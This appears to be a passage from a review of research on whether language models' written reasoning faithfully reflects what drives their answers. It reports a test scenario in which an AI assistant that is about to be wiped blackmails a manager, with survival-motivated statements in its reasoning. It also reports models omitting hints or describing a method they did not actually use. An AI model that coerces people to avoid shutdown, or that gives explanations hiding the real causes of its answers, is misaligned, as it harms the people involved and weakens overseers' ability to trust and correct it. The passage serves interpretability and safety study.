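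Macar and colleagues compared edits with resampling, in which the model itself writes several possible next sentences and the researchers keep one with the meaning they want. Their main test was a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a manager is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The researchers inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into reasoning that had led to blackmail. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other texts had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

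They also recorded how often the reasoning just after the insertion continued as if nothing had happened. The figures are percentages.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| Another model | 26 | 26 | 24 |
| Same model, another text | 28 | 18 | 23 |
| Resampled | 11 | 7 | 32 |

In mathematics, the models ignored resampled sentences most often and the researchers' own sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Resampled sentences may also do better in the blackmail scenario partly because they are more specific. "However, that's speculative" rejects the idea just before it, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. Resampling is still the better default for measuring what a step normally does, because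 it compares texts that the model could have written. But testing whether a person could steer the model by changing its reasoning requires editing.

Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence. Readers would naturally take the statements about survival as the motive, so even when a model's written reasoning as a whole affects what it does, the reason it gives may have almost no effect.

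Researchers can also put the hint into the reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the model continues from a planted hint as if the hint were its own writing. The prompt is identical in every condition, so any systematic change in the answer must come from the planted text. This measures the effect of the reasoning (M) on the answer (Y), but not the whole indirect effect, which also depends on how the prompt changes M.

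Deleting a model's written reasoning tests whether the model needs it, while inserting a mistake tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes these two properties. A model might solve an easy sum without any reasoning and still follow an inserted mistake.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

Barez and colleagues call reasoning unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. In their definition of a faithful explanation, each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning should be sound. They do not require the text to disclose every internal computation, but a hint that reverses the answer is clearly a critical cause.

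Zaman and Srivastava, replying to an earlier version of this argument, call such reasoning incomplete. A network performs many computations in parallel, so any short text about them must leave things out. They think what matters is whether the text that is included reflects the computation. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes a similar point about people, whose explanations also omit many influences and are not expected to be complete.

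To support their view, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would acknowledge the hint. With the professor hint and 16 texts, the chance was almost 90 percent for Gemma but below 50 percent for the other two small models. They infer that the models often omitted the hint because space was limited. But if each text has a 13 percent chance of acknowledging the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 89 percent. Gemma's result is therefore consistent with a model that omits the hint 87 percent of the time, for whatever reason. A user normally sees only one text. With metadata and black squares, sampling more texts made little difference.

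Some explanations describe a different procedure from the one the model used, rather than just leaving part of it out. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route inside the network estimated the sum, using something like a lookup table. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

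"Complete" has a second meaning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as incomplete when the prompt also influences the answer through the direct path, which bypasses the reasoning. By that standard, the reasoning would be complete if a black squares hint affected the answer only through it, even though no reader could learn of the hint from the text. Barez and colleagues would still call the text unfaithful.

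Mediation analysis can't settle whether to call reasoning that omits a hint unfaithful, since both sides can accept that unmentioned hints have indirect effects. Barez and colleagues distinguish causal reasoning, whose steps affect the answer, from faithful reasoning, which must also disclose the important causes. They grant that Zaman and Srivastava may be right that hint tests overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is dangerous. They are concerned about how people use the written reasoning. In a sample of 1,000 papers about chain of thought, they estimate that 21.7 percent relied on the reasoning as an account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

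For someone checking a model's reasoning, how a hint affects the answer matters more than what the effect is called. A hint that acts through the text may leave a visible bad step, such as the move from "unobstructed" to "open", while one that acts directly may leave no error in the text to find. Even a visible bad step can be hard to spot. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports that, in informal tests, even leading models often agreed with reasoning that a hint had biased, although they could easily answer the same questions by themselves.
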